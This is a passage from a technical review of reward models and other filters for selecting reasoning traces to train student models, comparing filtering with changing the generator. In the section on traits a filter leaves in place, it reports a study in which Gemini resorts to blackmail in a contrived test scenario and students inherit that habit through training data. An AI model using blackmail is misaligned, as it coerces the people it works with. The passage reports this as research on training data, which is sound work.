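Here $e_t$ is the difference between the predicted and the actual reward for step $t$, and the bar means an average over all the steps. The same difference for the trajectory-level reward is $e_{\text{final}}$, and the two $\lambda$s set the balance between the terms. After training, the reward model needs neither GPT-4o nor any sampled solutions. It predicts the rewards for a new trace and ranks traces by

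$$\text{score} = \bar{u} + \alpha v,$$

where $\bar{u}$ is the average predicted step reward and $v$ is the predicted trajectory-level reward.

### What the selected traces taught a student

To test selection, the team used the 7B version of ReasonFlux-PRM to pick the top 1,000 traces, then trained the same student with the same settings as in its earlier comparison of PRMs. The last column uses the same noise calculation as before.

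| Test | s1K | ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | Extra correct answers | In standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 2 of 30 | 0.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 of 15 | 0 |
| MATH500 | 78.8% | 84.8% | 30 of 500 | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.4% | 47.5% | 12 of 198 | 1.2 |

Only the gain on MATH500 clearly exceeds test noise by itself. Over all four tests, the student gave 44 more correct answers than the s1K student, a difference of 2.7 standard errors, and 58 more than the student trained on the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM's selection. So the student seems to be better, at least in this one training run. The average gain over s1K is 4.7 points. The paper's abstract reports a 12.1% gain for fine-tuning without naming the baseline.

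The team also varied $\alpha$, the weight on the trajectory-level reward:

| $\alpha$ | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 | Correct out of 545 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 26.7% | 6.7% | 81.2% | 415 |
| 0.8 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 83.6% | 435 |
| 1.0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 84.8% | 439 |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 83.2% | 432 |

No row matches the headline result, whose AIME 2024 score appears only at $\alpha = 0.8$ and whose MATH500 score appears only at 1.0. The headline scores could come from a repeat run or from taking the better setting for each test. At $\alpha = 1.0$, the advantage over s1K on AIME 2024 disappears, and at 0.8 the advantage on MATH500 shrinks to 4.8 points, just under two standard errors. The conclusion still holds either way, because every row has more correct answers across the three tests than s1K's 409, though the row for 0.1 has only 6 more.

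The three larger weights give almost the same total, possibly because averaging step rewards over a long trajectory leaves little variation between traces. Suppose that the average step reward has a standard deviation of 0.05 across traces, the trajectory reward has one of 0.25, and the two are independent. The trajectory reward then supplies 20% of the variance in the score at $\alpha = 0.1$, 94% at 0.8 and 98% at 1.5. These standard deviations are invented, but if the real ones are similar, the selection depended mostly on the reward model's prediction of whether a small Qwen model could follow the plan, and very little on its scores for individual steps. The filter would then tend to favour problems that the small model could solve. Muennighoff and colleagues did the opposite for s1K and removed every question a Qwen model of the same size could solve. A run without the trajectory reward,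 and another without the step rewards, would show which part matters.

A more serious problem is that the paper names two different pools. Several passages say that ReasonFlux-PRM selected from the 59,000 traces behind s1K. The appendix on downstream tasks says that it selected from OpenThoughts-114K, a public set of 114,000 reasoning examples, but the appendix also describes the set-up as exactly the same as before. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the thinking trajectories in OpenThoughts. *AIR* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a study of data selection, confirms that Gemini wrote all 59,000 traces behind s1K and notes that s1K's questions train better students with R1's traces than with Gemini's. If the pool was OpenThoughts, some of the 44 extra answers may come from the change of generator rather than the filter.

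In reinforcement learning, adding ReasonFlux-PRM's score to a rule-based reward raised two 7-billion-parameter models' results on the same four tests by 2.2 to 6.0 points, averaged over 16 runs.

### Separation by quality or by source

Zou and colleagues also repeated their comparison of R1 and Gemini traces for the s1K problems using ReasonFlux-PRM. The Qwen PRM's scores for the two generators had overlapped heavily, but ReasonFlux-PRM's are clearly separated. They take this as proof that ReasonFlux-PRM distinguishes the quality of different models' traces and gives a reliable signal for selecting data.

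The two generators' accuracy on these problems is too similar for correctness alone to separate their traces cleanly. R1's traces could still be better in other ways, and one reason to think so is that students trained on them are stronger. But it would be surprising if nearly every trace from one generator were better than nearly every trace from the other.

Another possible explanation is that the training data came mainly from OpenThoughts, and therefore from R1. The loss fits the level of the scores for R1's traces, but if the training set has no Gemini traces, it doesn't constrain the level of theirs, so $d$ in the earlier sum could take any value for Gemini. ReasonFlux-PRM may simply score text differently when it resembles the training data. The reward's definition could also favour one generator's style, because alignment rises when a generator's thinking is worded like its final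 responses, and coherence depends on how much text falls between two blank lines.

Three tests would help to tell these explanations apart:

| Test | If scores follow quality | If scores follow the source |
|---|---|---|
| Compare right and wrong traces within each generator | Right traces score higher for both R1 and Gemini | The ranking is poor, at least for Gemini |
| Rewrite Gemini's traces in R1's style without changing the reasoning | Scores barely move | Scores move towards R1's |
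| Score a third generator that is absent from the training data | Its average fits its independent grades | Its average depends on how closely it resembles R1 |

The within-generator test would take almost no extra work, because the s1K traces already have correctness grades and Zou and colleagues have already scored them. With about 536 right and 464 wrong Gemini traces, the standard error of the AUC would be about 0.02, so even an AUC of 0.60 would be clear evidence that the scores distinguish right traces from wrong ones. Zou and colleagues don't report this test, but they do show one wrong solution in which the reward drops from 0.895 to 0.297 at the step where maximizing is confused with minimizing, so the scores respond to at least some errors.

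Nobody has tested ReasonFlux-PRM on restyled traces. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five other PRMs using structural changes that preserve correctness and found that each had its own weaknesses, so their results can't be assumed to apply to ReasonFlux-PRM.

If GPT-4o was the judge in practice as well as in the example, ReasonFlux-PRM learned to predict GPT-4o's judgments of another model's reasoning. The human checks in *Beyond the First Error* showed that these judgments aren't very reliable on long traces. Random mistakes would mostly add noise to the scores, but a consistent bias would do more harm, because it would raise the score of every trace from a generator that shared it. Training a second version on another judge's labels would reveal such a bias, but the team reports no such run. A judge's approval also doesn't show that a trace will teach well, because that depends on the student, as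 Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Beyond the Answer*.

### Tests on other generators

Best-of-N selection shows whether ReasonFlux-PRM can rank traces from a single generator, which covers part of the within-generator test. In Zou and colleagues' own experiment, it beat the larger Qwen PRM, a Skywork PRM and majority voting, which takes the most common answer. But the generator was the student they had fine-tuned in the selection test, apparently the version trained on traces ReasonFlux-PRM had selected. If so, the student had already learned to imitate traces the reward model scored highly.

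Other teams have run the test on generators with no such connection. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrajSelector*, used Qwen3-8B on six sets of competition problems. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, used OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and a large Qwen3 model on AIME 2025, with five repeats. (This is a third team led by a Zhang, separate from the makers of the entropy-regularized model and of the Qwen PRMs.) Both teams included the ordinary 7B Qwen PRM:

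| Generator and number of candidates | No selection | Qwen 7B PRM | ReasonFlux-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 16 | 45.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, 32 | 46.4% | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, 16 | 80.0% | 83.3% | 84.7% |
| Qwen3-235B, 16 | 71.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% |

ReasonFlux-PRM does better than no selection in every row, so its scores carry some information about traces from generators it wasn't trained on. The effect is modest. In Yu and colleagues' test, it produced 11 more correct answers out of 260 with either 16 or 32 candidates. Majority voting did better than either reward model, with 53.1% and 54.2%.

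The comparison with the Qwen PRM weakens the case for special training more. Each model scores higher in two rows, by margins too small to mean much. In Zhang and colleagues' test, both reward models also received the final response, which is the kind of text an ordinary PRM is trained on, so a test on thinking alone might favour ReasonFlux-PRM more. ReasonFlux-PRM had a large advantage in selecting training data, but it had no similar advantage here in selecting answers.

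Zhang and colleagues also ran a test much closer to data filtering. They collected 1,497 pairs of traces in which both traces solve the same problem correctly, but a judge consistently preferred one trace's reasoning. As after rejection sampling, checking the final answers cannot distinguish the traces. ReasonFlux-PRM agreed with the judge on 62.5% of the pairs, far above chance. The Qwen PRM agreed on 46.3%, nearly three standard errors below chance, so it slightly favored the reasoning that the judge ranked lower.

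This is the best available evidence that training on thinking trajectories teaches a reward model something about reasoning quality beyond correctness, but it doesn't settle the question about source. The traces came from three families of generator, one of them Llama models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. If a pair compares a trace from one of those models with one from OpenAI's family, a preference for R1's style could count as right or wrong, depending on the judge's own preference. Results for each pairing of generators, and for pairs from a single generator, would show how much this matters, but the paper gives only the overall figure.

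Best-of-N also can't fully serve as the third test, because it compares responses from the same generator, so any constant offset in the reward model's scores for that generator cancels out. The third test requires scoring R1, Gemini and a new generator on the same problems and comparing their average scores with independent grades. Nobody appears to have done this.

### Learning from comparisons between traces

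The pairs come from Zhang and colleagues' work on their Thinking Reward Model (TRM). (*From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) describes a different TRM, a "thinking-supervised reward model" that scores sentences in open-domain answers.) Zhang and colleagues' TRM differs from ReasonFlux-PRM on three points they criticise. They object that ReasonFlux-PRM mixes the quality of the reasoning with the correctness of the answer, looks mainly at neighbouring steps, and learns from absolute scores that are hard to calibrate.

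They began with 64,000 mathematics and science problems. Seven models from the Qwen3, DeepSeek-Distill and GPT-OSS families each generated four traces per problem, and the team kept only traces with correct answers. They split these into steps at blank lines, then merged fragments, using opening words that tend to mark a new step, such as "so" and "but". They chose the words separately for each family because GPT-OSS often begins a new step with "need", while the other two families use "therefore" more.

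DeepSeek-V3.2 then turned each trace into a graph by identifying which earlier steps each step continues from. A false start is a branch that ends without leading to the answer. The judge compared two traces for the same problem on whether the overall structure wastes effort, whether it stays coherent and on target, whether individual steps are redundant, and whether they are valid. It judged the structure from one-sentence summaries of the branches, and the steps from only the path that leads to the answer. It made each comparison three times in each order, and the team dropped ties and inconsistent verdicts. The whole process cost about $5,000 and produced 103,000 training pairs. The team trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on these pairs, using the Bradley–Terry loss, to score traces.

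TRM agreed with the judge on 88.6% of the held-out pairs, compared with 62.5% for ReasonFlux-PRM. The comparison is unfair to ReasonFlux-PRM because TRM trained on the same judge's verdicts about the same generators. The verdicts look sound. On a sample of 400 pairs, human experts agreed with 90.0% of them, leaving out ties, and three language models from other companies agreed with 86.3% to 93.0%.

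In best-of-16 selection, TRM raised GPT-OSS-120B to 86.7% and the large Qwen3 model to 78.7%, a little above both PRMs. On AIME 2024, it raised Qwen3-8B from 44.7% to 64.0%, although TRM had never trained on a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that better reasoning leads to better outcomes. Length could explain part of the gains, because TRM's training labels penalize wasted effort, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that shorter attempts at the same problem are more often right. The comparison doesn't include a baseline that picks the shortest trace.

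The important change for filtering mixed pools is that several generators answered each problem in TRM's training data. A pair of traces from two different generators constrains the offset between them, which ReasonFlux-PRM's training data could not do. This constraint only covers the seven models used. TRM's best-of-N tests used three of them and a larger model from the Qwen3 family, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar generators. R1 itself and Gemini are absent. TRM also compares traces only within a problem, so its scores are better suited to picking one trace per problem than the top 1,000 from a pool. Zhang and colleagues use it to select answers and to guide reinforcement learning, but they don't train a student on traces it has filtered.

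A simpler option is to ask a language model to grade each trace directly. *Rewarding Better Thinking for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) uses this as a baseline, with instructions to ignore the final answer and not to reward length for its own sake. The grader picks one of five levels, from "very poor" to "excellent". Five levels may be enough for a training signal, but if a filter has to keep 1,000 traces out of 59,000, far more than 1,000 would probably tie at the top.

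Other recent reward models use signals from inside the generator. Yu and colleagues' selector uses the internal states that Qwen3-8B produces at the end of each step, and reached 58.8% with 32 candidates, well above every text-based reward model they tried. *From Rewarding What Models Say to How They Think* (2026) scores internal states and attention patterns, on the grounds that nearly identical text can come from different internal processes. Developers who collect traces through a company's interface, as Muennighoff and colleagues did with Gemini, do not receive these states. They could run the text through an open model and score that model's states, but these would reflect how the open model processes the trace, not how Gemini produced it.

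## Filtering traces compared with changing the generator

A developer who isn't satisfied with a set of traces can filter it or have a different model write new ones. Most of the tests described so far compare filters with each other. Comparing a filter with random sampling from the same traces, and with changing the generator, also helps show whether the filter is worth using.

### A reward model and a random correct trace

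Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), a public attempt to rebuild DeepSeek-R1's training data and methods, directly tests a reward model against random selection. The team gave R1 400,000 math problems and collected 800,000 traces, usually two per problem and sometimes four. They allowed each trace up to 16,000 tokens because R1 could solve only 75% of the problems in under 8,000.

Math-Verify, a program that parses mathematical expressions, then compared the final answers with reference answers and found at least one correct trace for 55% of the problems. It couldn't parse some of the reference answers, so the team had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct compare answers for some of the rejected problems, which recovered another 28,000. The final dataset has about 220,000 problems.

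When a problem had more than one correct trace, the team used Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, an outcome reward model from Alibaba, to choose one. They gave the model the problem and each trace's final response, without the thinking trajectory, and kept the trace with the highest score. Training on these traces worked no better than training on one random correct trace per problem.

This should have been an easy setting for a reward model because the candidates answered the same problem and came from the same generator, so neither offset could distort the ranking. Hugging Face gives no figures for the comparison, but the result has at least three possible explanations.

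One is that there were so few candidates. As calculated earlier, keeping the better of two traces at a correlation of 0.2 raises teaching value by only 0.11 standard deviations, which would be very hard to see in a test. The project's final student scored 90.6% on MATH-500, and the standard error of the difference between two students at that level is about 1.8 points. For the gain to reach two standard errors, one standard deviation of teaching value would have to be worth about 33 points of accuracy. Even with a perfect judge of teaching value, one standard deviation would have to be worth 6.5 points.

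Removing the thinking before scoring may also have hurt. Two correct final responses to the same problem can be nearly identical, even if one thinking trajectory went straight to the answer and the other wandered for 10,000 tokens. The student learns from both the thinking and the final response, but the reward model scored only the final response, where the candidates probably differ least. Hugging Face suggests scoring the whole trace instead, but that might not help, because this reward model is older than R1 and was probably never trained on thinking like R1's. Zou and colleagues' student did slightly better when the Qwen PRM ranked traces by their final responses alone, though they were ranking traces across different problems, whose final responses vary much more.

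The last possibility is that the traces that passed the answer check differed little in quality. They must have differed somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues' judge consistently preferred some correct traces to others for the same problem. But those preferences were partly about wasted effort, and nobody has shown how much wasted effort in the traces affects a student model fine-tuned on them.

The small number of candidates is probably enough to explain the result. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that reward models can't rank correct traces. It is better evidence about sampling two traces and using a 72-billion-parameter model to pick one.

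The choice of problems did noticeably affect results in the same project. Hugging Face split the dataset into a default part of 94,000 problems and an extension of 131,000. Student models did worse after training on the extension, probably because it contains simpler school questions.

### Answer filters in OpenThoughts

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *OpenThoughts*, tested filters on many more candidates per question. They ran over 1,000 controlled experiments on how to build a reasoning dataset, changing one stage of the pipeline at a time. For each variant, they built a training set of 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the student's accuracy over eight benchmarks in mathematics, code and science. R1 generated the traces except in experiments that varied the generator.

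To test answer filters, they collected 63,200 answers, 16 per question, applied a filter, and drew 31,600 examples from those that passed. None of the filters used a reward model. The closest used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each answer was correct. Another used GPT-4o-mini to pick out the answers that agreed with the majority. Other filters kept the shortest or longest answers, or removed answers that had long paragraphs or weren't entirely in English.

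One filter used fastText, a small and fast text classifier. For code, the team trained it to distinguish R1's answers to programming problems from GPT-4o-mini's. It therefore detects which model wrote an answer, which a reward model's score is not supposed to do. Since R1 had written every answer in the pool, the filter kept the ones that looked most typical of R1.

Each column below is for one subject of training data, and each figure is the student's average score over all eight benchmarks. Most standard errors are around half a point.

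| Training data | Code | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, random half | 39.8 | 41.6 | 36.5 |
| R1, all answers (twice the data) | 42.2 | 41.9 | 38.3 |
| R1, best filter | 42.3 | 41.1 | 37.5 |
| R1, approved by GPT-4o-mini | 40.7 | 40.0 | 35.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 44.2 | 44.2 | 39.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 29.0 | 30.6 | 21.7 |

No filter clearly beat training on all the answers, so Guha and colleagues left answer filtering out of their final pipeline. That was sensible for them, but the unfiltered set is twice as large as the filtered ones, so a random half is a fairer baseline for testing whether a filter picks better traces. Compared with the random half, the best filter for each subject scored 2.5 points higher on code (fastText), 1.0 higher on science (longest answers) and 0.5 lower on mathematics.

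Even the gain on code is doubtful. Seven of the eight code filters beat the random half, including the ones for short and long answers. In the mathematics experiments, these two filters keep the eight shortest and the eight longest of each question's 16 answers, so together they cover the whole pool. If the code versions work the same way, a random half should score near the two filters' average of 41.5. It scored 39.8, so the random draw was probably unlucky, and the fastText filter's real advantage may be under a point.

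On the mathematics benchmarks, the student trained on the mathematical answers that GPT-4o-mini approved scored 61.4%, compared with 64.8% for the random half, a gap of 2.4 standard errors. One possible reason is that GPT-4o-mini is weaker at mathematics than R1 and rejects correct answers it can't verify. These would mostly be answers to hard questions, so the filter would make the training set easier. Guha and colleagues don't report how difficult the remaining questions were. Removing code answers with long paragraphs also did serious damage, cutting the average to 30.3.

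### Changing who writes the traces

Switching from R1 to QwQ-32B, a much smaller model, helped in all three subjects. Compared with the random half of R1's answers, the gain was 4.4 points on code and 2.6 each on mathematics and science. On the mathematics benchmarks alone, QwQ's mathematical traces raised the student's score from 64.8% to 71.6%.

The size of QwQ's lead over R1 depends on which R1 figures we use. The paper's main comparison of generators gives R1 42.3 for code and 41.6 for mathematics. These match the earlier results for the fastText filter and the random half in every column, so Guha and colleagues seem to have reused those runs. Their appendix lists 38.0 and 40.6, with an unusually large standard error of 1.5 for code. QwQ therefore leads by 1.9 to 6.2 points on code and 2.6 to 3.6 on mathematics. Even the smallest lead, 1.9 points on code, is over R1 traces selected by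 the best filter the team found.

A bad choice of generator lowers the student's score far more than a bad choice of filter usually does. A student trained on traces from Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a Microsoft model, scored 11 to 15 points lower than one trained on a random half of R1's answers.

QwQ was the better generator even though R1 is the better reasoner. R1 beats QwQ by 9 points on CodeElo, a programming benchmark, by 8 on GPQA Diamond, and by 23 on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. QwQ's traces might have been easier for the student to learn from because both models come from the Qwen family, but testing that would require students from other families.

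In *OpenMathInstruct-2*, Toshniwal and colleagues (2024) found that data from a strong generator gave a 7.8% advantage over the same amount of data from a weaker one. They also found that student models tolerated training sets with up to 20% low-quality solutions, which leaves less for a filter to improve.

The final OpenThoughts dataset has 1.2 million examples, with up to 16 QwQ answers per question and no filtering of answers. Across 12 benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on it scored an average of 12.4 points higher than DeepSeek's own distilled model of that size. The project's earlier set of 114,000 examples, which Zou and colleagues name as their pool in an appendix, had dropped traces with wrong answers. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), which covers problems with images, similarly kept all 583,000 of its examples, because filtering by length and filtering by difficulty each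 lowered its student's performance, apparently by making the answers less diverse.

### How much harm do bad traces do?

Filtering out bad traces can help a student model only as much as those traces were harming it. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (2022) reports that human reviewers found faulty reasoning in 28% of the traces that had reached the right answer to questions about dates. Yet student models trained on all the right-answer traces did 5 to 11% better than those trained only on the traces the reviewers had approved. The stricter filter left fewer examples, and the paper describes the result as a trade-off between quality and quantity.

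Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Shape of Thought*, went further and trained students only on traces with wrong final answers. They sampled 64 solutions per problem, mostly from Google's Gemma-2-27B-IT, and sorted them by whether the answer was right. From these they built one training set of right-answer traces and one of wrong-answer traces, of roughly equal size. Where human solutions existed, those made a third set. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, MBPP (short Python programs) and Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to hit a target. These are the students' accuracies:

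| Task | Student | Human traces | Wrong answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Gemma 2B | 29% | 40% | 38% |
| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 39% | 59% | 58% |
| MATH500 | Gemma 2B | 17% | 19% | 23% |
| MATH500 | Gemma 9B | 30% | 32% | 34% |
| MBPP | Gemma 2B | 22% | 26% | 29% |
| MBPP | Llama 8B | 40% | 43% | 49% |
| MBPP | Qwen 1.5B | 28% | 45% | 47% |
| Countdown | Gemma 2B | – | 16% | 36% |
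| Countdown | Llama 8B | – | 21% | 38% |
| Countdown | Qwen 1.5B | – | 18% | 34% |

Students trained on the wrong-answer traces scored higher than those trained on the human solutions in every comparison, although on MATH500 the gap was only 2 points, which is within the noise of a 500-problem test. All the figures are also slightly inflated, because each is the highest test accuracy the student reached at any point in training.

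The comparison between the last two columns matters more for filtering, because the same generator wrote both sets. Traces with right answers do better in 8 of the 10 comparisons, and the two losses, both on GSM8K, are small. So the answer check still helps, by 16 to 20 points on Countdown and 2 to 6 on programs, but it doesn't help on GSM8K.

One reason for the small differences is that the answer check sorts reasoning rather crudely. Chandra and colleagues read ten right-answer and ten wrong-answer traces from each of two generators, Gemma and Qwen. Most of the wrong-answer traces had only minor problems (6 of 10 for Gemma and 7 of 10 for Qwen), while 4 of Gemma's 10 right-answer traces and 2 of Qwen's were fundamentally flawed. One of the flawed Gemma traces is for a problem in which a student must pick four courses from six, including English and at least one of the two mathematics courses.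 Gemma counts the 3 programs that include both mathematics courses. It then counts "English, Algebra, and another math course" and "English, Geometry, and another math course" as 3 more each, although both describe the same 3 programs. The total is 9, which happens to be correct.

A reward model that judged the reasoning could in principle catch this. To estimate what catching it would be worth, we can use another of the study's experiments. The team had Gemma write thoroughly flawed traces, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them into the right-answer set for MATH. Accuracy for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma student fell steadily:

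| Share of flawed traces | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MATH500 | 23% | 18% | 14% | 12% | 8% |

Chandra and colleagues describe the result at 25% as tolerance because the student still matches one trained on human solutions, but it has lost 5 of its 23 points. Their student seems less tolerant than Toshniwal and colleagues' students were at 20%, possibly because a typical low-quality solution still contains some sound steps, while Chandra and colleagues' traces were deliberately bad.

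If accuracy falls roughly linearly at first, each percentage point of flawed traces lowers it by 0.2 points. Suppose, as before, that 7% of the traces that pass an answer check have bad reasoning. Removing all of them would raise accuracy by about 1.4 points. In the earlier calculation, RetrievalPRM reduced the share to 5.4%, which would raise accuracy by about 0.3 points, but it discarded 38% of the traces. Lucky answers are presumably less harmful than fabricated lemmas, so even 0.3 may be too high.

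### Traces that suit the student

Chandra and colleagues mainly attribute the weak results with human solutions to how different those solutions are from anything the student would write. They had Gemma-2-27B-IT reword the human solutions for MATH without changing the content, in effect changing the generator of the wording but not of the reasoning. This raised the 2-billion-parameter student from 17% to 20% and the 9-billion-parameter one from 30% to 37%, above the 34% that student reached with Gemma's own correct solutions.

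The rewording was supposed to move the solutions closer to the student's own distribution, but their perplexity fell only slightly, from 3.996 to 3.873. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text more easily. Perhaps the rewording also made the steps easier to follow, which perplexity would not fully capture.

Predictability alone doesn't identify good training data either. At the start of training, the student's loss was 0.86 on human solutions, 0.57 on right-answer traces, 0.58 on wrong-answer traces and 0.59 on the completely flawed traces. The three kinds of traces were almost equally predictable to the student, but training on them led to accuracies of 23%, 19% and 8%, respectively. A filter that kept the most predictable traces would have trouble distinguishing them.

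A reward model measures something closer to the difference between those three sets than to the difference between human and machine wording. The two can conflict. Li and colleagues point out that the student also has to learn to predict the trace as a sequence, so missing steps, padding or unfamiliar phrasing can make a correct trace less useful for training. In their method, a second model rewrites drafts that reached the right answer, using the question, the supplied evidence and the original attempt. Unlike filtering, rewriting can produce a trace that suits the student even when the original pool had none.

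### Traits that a filter left in place

Some properties of a generator may appear in nearly all its traces, leaving no clean subset to select. The best evidence for this concerns behaviour, not reasoning quality. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail*, a research update from June 2026, examines why removing examples of an unwanted trait from supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data often doesn't remove the trait from the model. SFT is also how students are trained on traces. The filters used language models, not reward models, to label examples by topic or behaviour.

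The team studied three traits of Google's Gemini:

- Negative emotion: Gemini expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. A language model rates the intensity from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion: Gemini doubts that the year is really 2026. The test has 800 requests to summarise documents from that year.
- Blackmail: Gemini resorts to blackmail in a highly contrived scenario that gives it the opportunity.

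They started from the base version of Gemini 3 Flash and took 10,000 prompts from the training set of Olmo 3, an open model that doesn't show these traits. They held the prompts fixed and varied which model wrote the responses. With responses from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the student showed both date confusion and blackmail. With the original Olmo responses, which QwQ-32B and R1 had written, it didn't. Responses from two Chinese models, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, gave results like Olmo's. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of generator made little difference.

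Next, the team compared two ways of treating a suspicious subset of prompts. For 734 of the 10,000 prompts, either Gemini's or Olmo's response mentions a date. The team either dropped these prompts or kept them with Olmo's responses, and used Gemini's responses for all other prompts in both cases. Dropping the prompts had almost no effect on date confusion, while switching to Olmo's responses removed it. The results were the same for blackmail, with 540 prompts where a response involves role-play. In the reverse test, using Gemini's responses on just those prompts and Olmo's on the rest was enough to produce the trait.

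Google DeepMind lists seven possible explanations for why filters fail. The fixed-prompt experiment counts against several of them for date confusion and blackmail, because changing the generator wouldn't have removed these traits if the prompts had caused them or pretraining had fixed them in place. Another possible explanation is subliminal learning, where a model picks up traits from unrelated text written by a generator that started from the same weights. That is unlikely here because Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro started from different weights.

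Two explanations remain. The data left after filtering may contain mild versions of the trait that no filter detects, and the student may generalise from those. Or the student may infer from all the data what kind of assistant would write it, and then adopt that assistant's other habits. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. In random mixtures of the two sources, date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share, which the team takes as mild support for the second explanation.

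Dropping prompts and switching generators give the student different training data. Dropping 734 prompts leaves 9,266 responses, all by Gemini, and no example of another model handling dates. Switching the generator for those prompts gives the student 734 such examples, which a filter cannot provide because it only removes data.

Blackmail was even harder to filter. Using Gemini's responses for just 89 prompts, 0.9% of the data, raised the student's blackmail rate. The prompts came from a safety dataset, and one of the two models had refused each one, but refusals have no obvious connection to blackmail.

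It isn't clear how far this carries over to reasoning. A generator that rechecks every sum three times might pass that habit on however carefully developers select its traces. But the study didn't test habits of reasoning, and it chose traits already known to set Gemini apart. A wrong calculation in one trace is a more local fault and should be easier to filter out.

### When a filter is worth its cost

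The two options can be put on one scale. Let $m_A$ and $m_B$ be the average teaching values of traces from generators A and B for a given student. Changing from A to B gains $m_B - m_A$. By the earlier formula, filtering A's traces gains $\rho\, i\, \sigma_V$, where $\sigma_V$ is now the spread among A's traces. So the filter wins only if

$$\rho\, i\, \sigma_V > m_B - m_A.$$

R1 and QwQ differ by 2.6 points on mathematical data. If the filter's scores have a correlation of 0.2 with teaching value and there are two candidates per problem, the standard deviation of teaching value would have to be 23 points for filtering to gain as much as changing the generator. That isn't credible among traces that have passed an answer check, because replacing every correct trace with a fabricated one lowered performance by only 15 points in Chandra and colleagues' test. With 16 candidates, the selection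 intensity rises to 1.77 and the required standard deviation falls to about 7 points, which still seems high.

Generating extra candidates also takes a lot of compute. At the 15 to 25 traces per GPU-hour that Hugging Face reported, R1's 800,000 traces would have taken between 32,000 and 53,000 GPU-hours. Scoring a short final response takes a tiny fraction of the compute needed to generate a trace, so most of the compute used to choose one trace in 16 goes to generating the 15 that are discarded, which are often worth keeping. Guha and colleagues found that, at least for code and science, training on 16 answers to each question worked about as well as training on the same total number of answers to more questions.

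The calculation favours filtering when the pool contains many bad traces and the filter identifies them accurately. Countdown is one example, with a gap of 16 to 20 points between right and wrong answers. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) provides another. The project trained a reward model that reasons before it scores, using written checks of mathematical solutions as the training traces. One filter kept the 128,000 traces whose verdict on the whole solution was right. A stricter filter, which required the verdicts on individual steps to match reference labels, kept 65,000. Training on the smaller set produced a substantially better reward model.

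This is the opposite of the 2022 result with human-approved traces, where the larger set gave better results. The looser filter probably let through many traces with bad checking because a yes-or-no verdict is easy to get right by luck. The stricter filter also had reliable labels for every step, and a reward model's step scores would be much noisier.

Filtering questions has worked better than filtering answers. In OpenThoughts, keeping the mathematical questions that drew the longest answers from GPT-4.1-mini raised the average from 35.2 with random questions to 41.9, a larger gain than from any answer filter or the change to QwQ. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) found that more data helped even with random selection, and that selecting for difficulty and varied reasoning strategies helped further. One of its measures of difficulty was disagreement between generators, which can be measured without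 a reward model.

Question filters can also fail. When Guha and colleagues applied the same length rule with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4.1-mini, the average collapsed to 6.8. They don't explain why. GPT-4o-mini may have repeated itself at length on some questions, and a rule that keeps the longest responses would have selected those questions.

Reward models are probably most promising as filters on tasks without reference answers. The pool then still contains its wrong answers, so a good score can remove much more, and the simple check that accounted for most of the benefit on Countdown isn't available. The LogiQA pipeline had no reference answers, and its students improved after filtering, though there was no random subset for comparison. On mathematics with known answers, the first thing to try is a different generator on a few thousand of the same problems.

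## Higher reward scores and worse students

Reward models often give higher scores to solutions from a stronger generator, so a filter choosing from a mixed pool tends to keep those. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps a small student. In their main experiment, the training sets with the highest scores produced the worst students, and the student learned more from its own solutions than from GPT-5.2's.

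The student was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model from Alibaba. It attempted 100,000 problems from NuminaMath-CoT, a public collection of maths problems with worked solutions, eight times each. The team kept one correct solution for each problem the student solved, which left about 34,000 problems. GPT-5.2 then deleted stray text at the start of these solutions and tidied the final answers. It also discarded solutions with very bad reasoning or no working, so the student's "own" set had already been mildly filtered.

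The team built three more training sets for the same problems. The first contains the student's solutions as edited by GPT-5.2, which was told to fix errors and gaps with as few changes as possible. The second contains solutions GPT-5.2 wrote from scratch, and the third contains the solutions supplied with NuminaMath. A 72-billion-parameter reward model from Alibaba, apparently the one Hugging Face used in Open R1, scored all four sets.

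The accuracies below are averages over five math benchmarks. The team trained these students with Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), a variant of fine-tuning that gives less weight to tokens the student assigns a low probability.

| Training solutions | Mean reward score | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 30.02% |
| NuminaMath | 1.78 | 31.28% |
| Student's, edited by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 34.06% |
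| Student's own | 1.47 | 37.06% |

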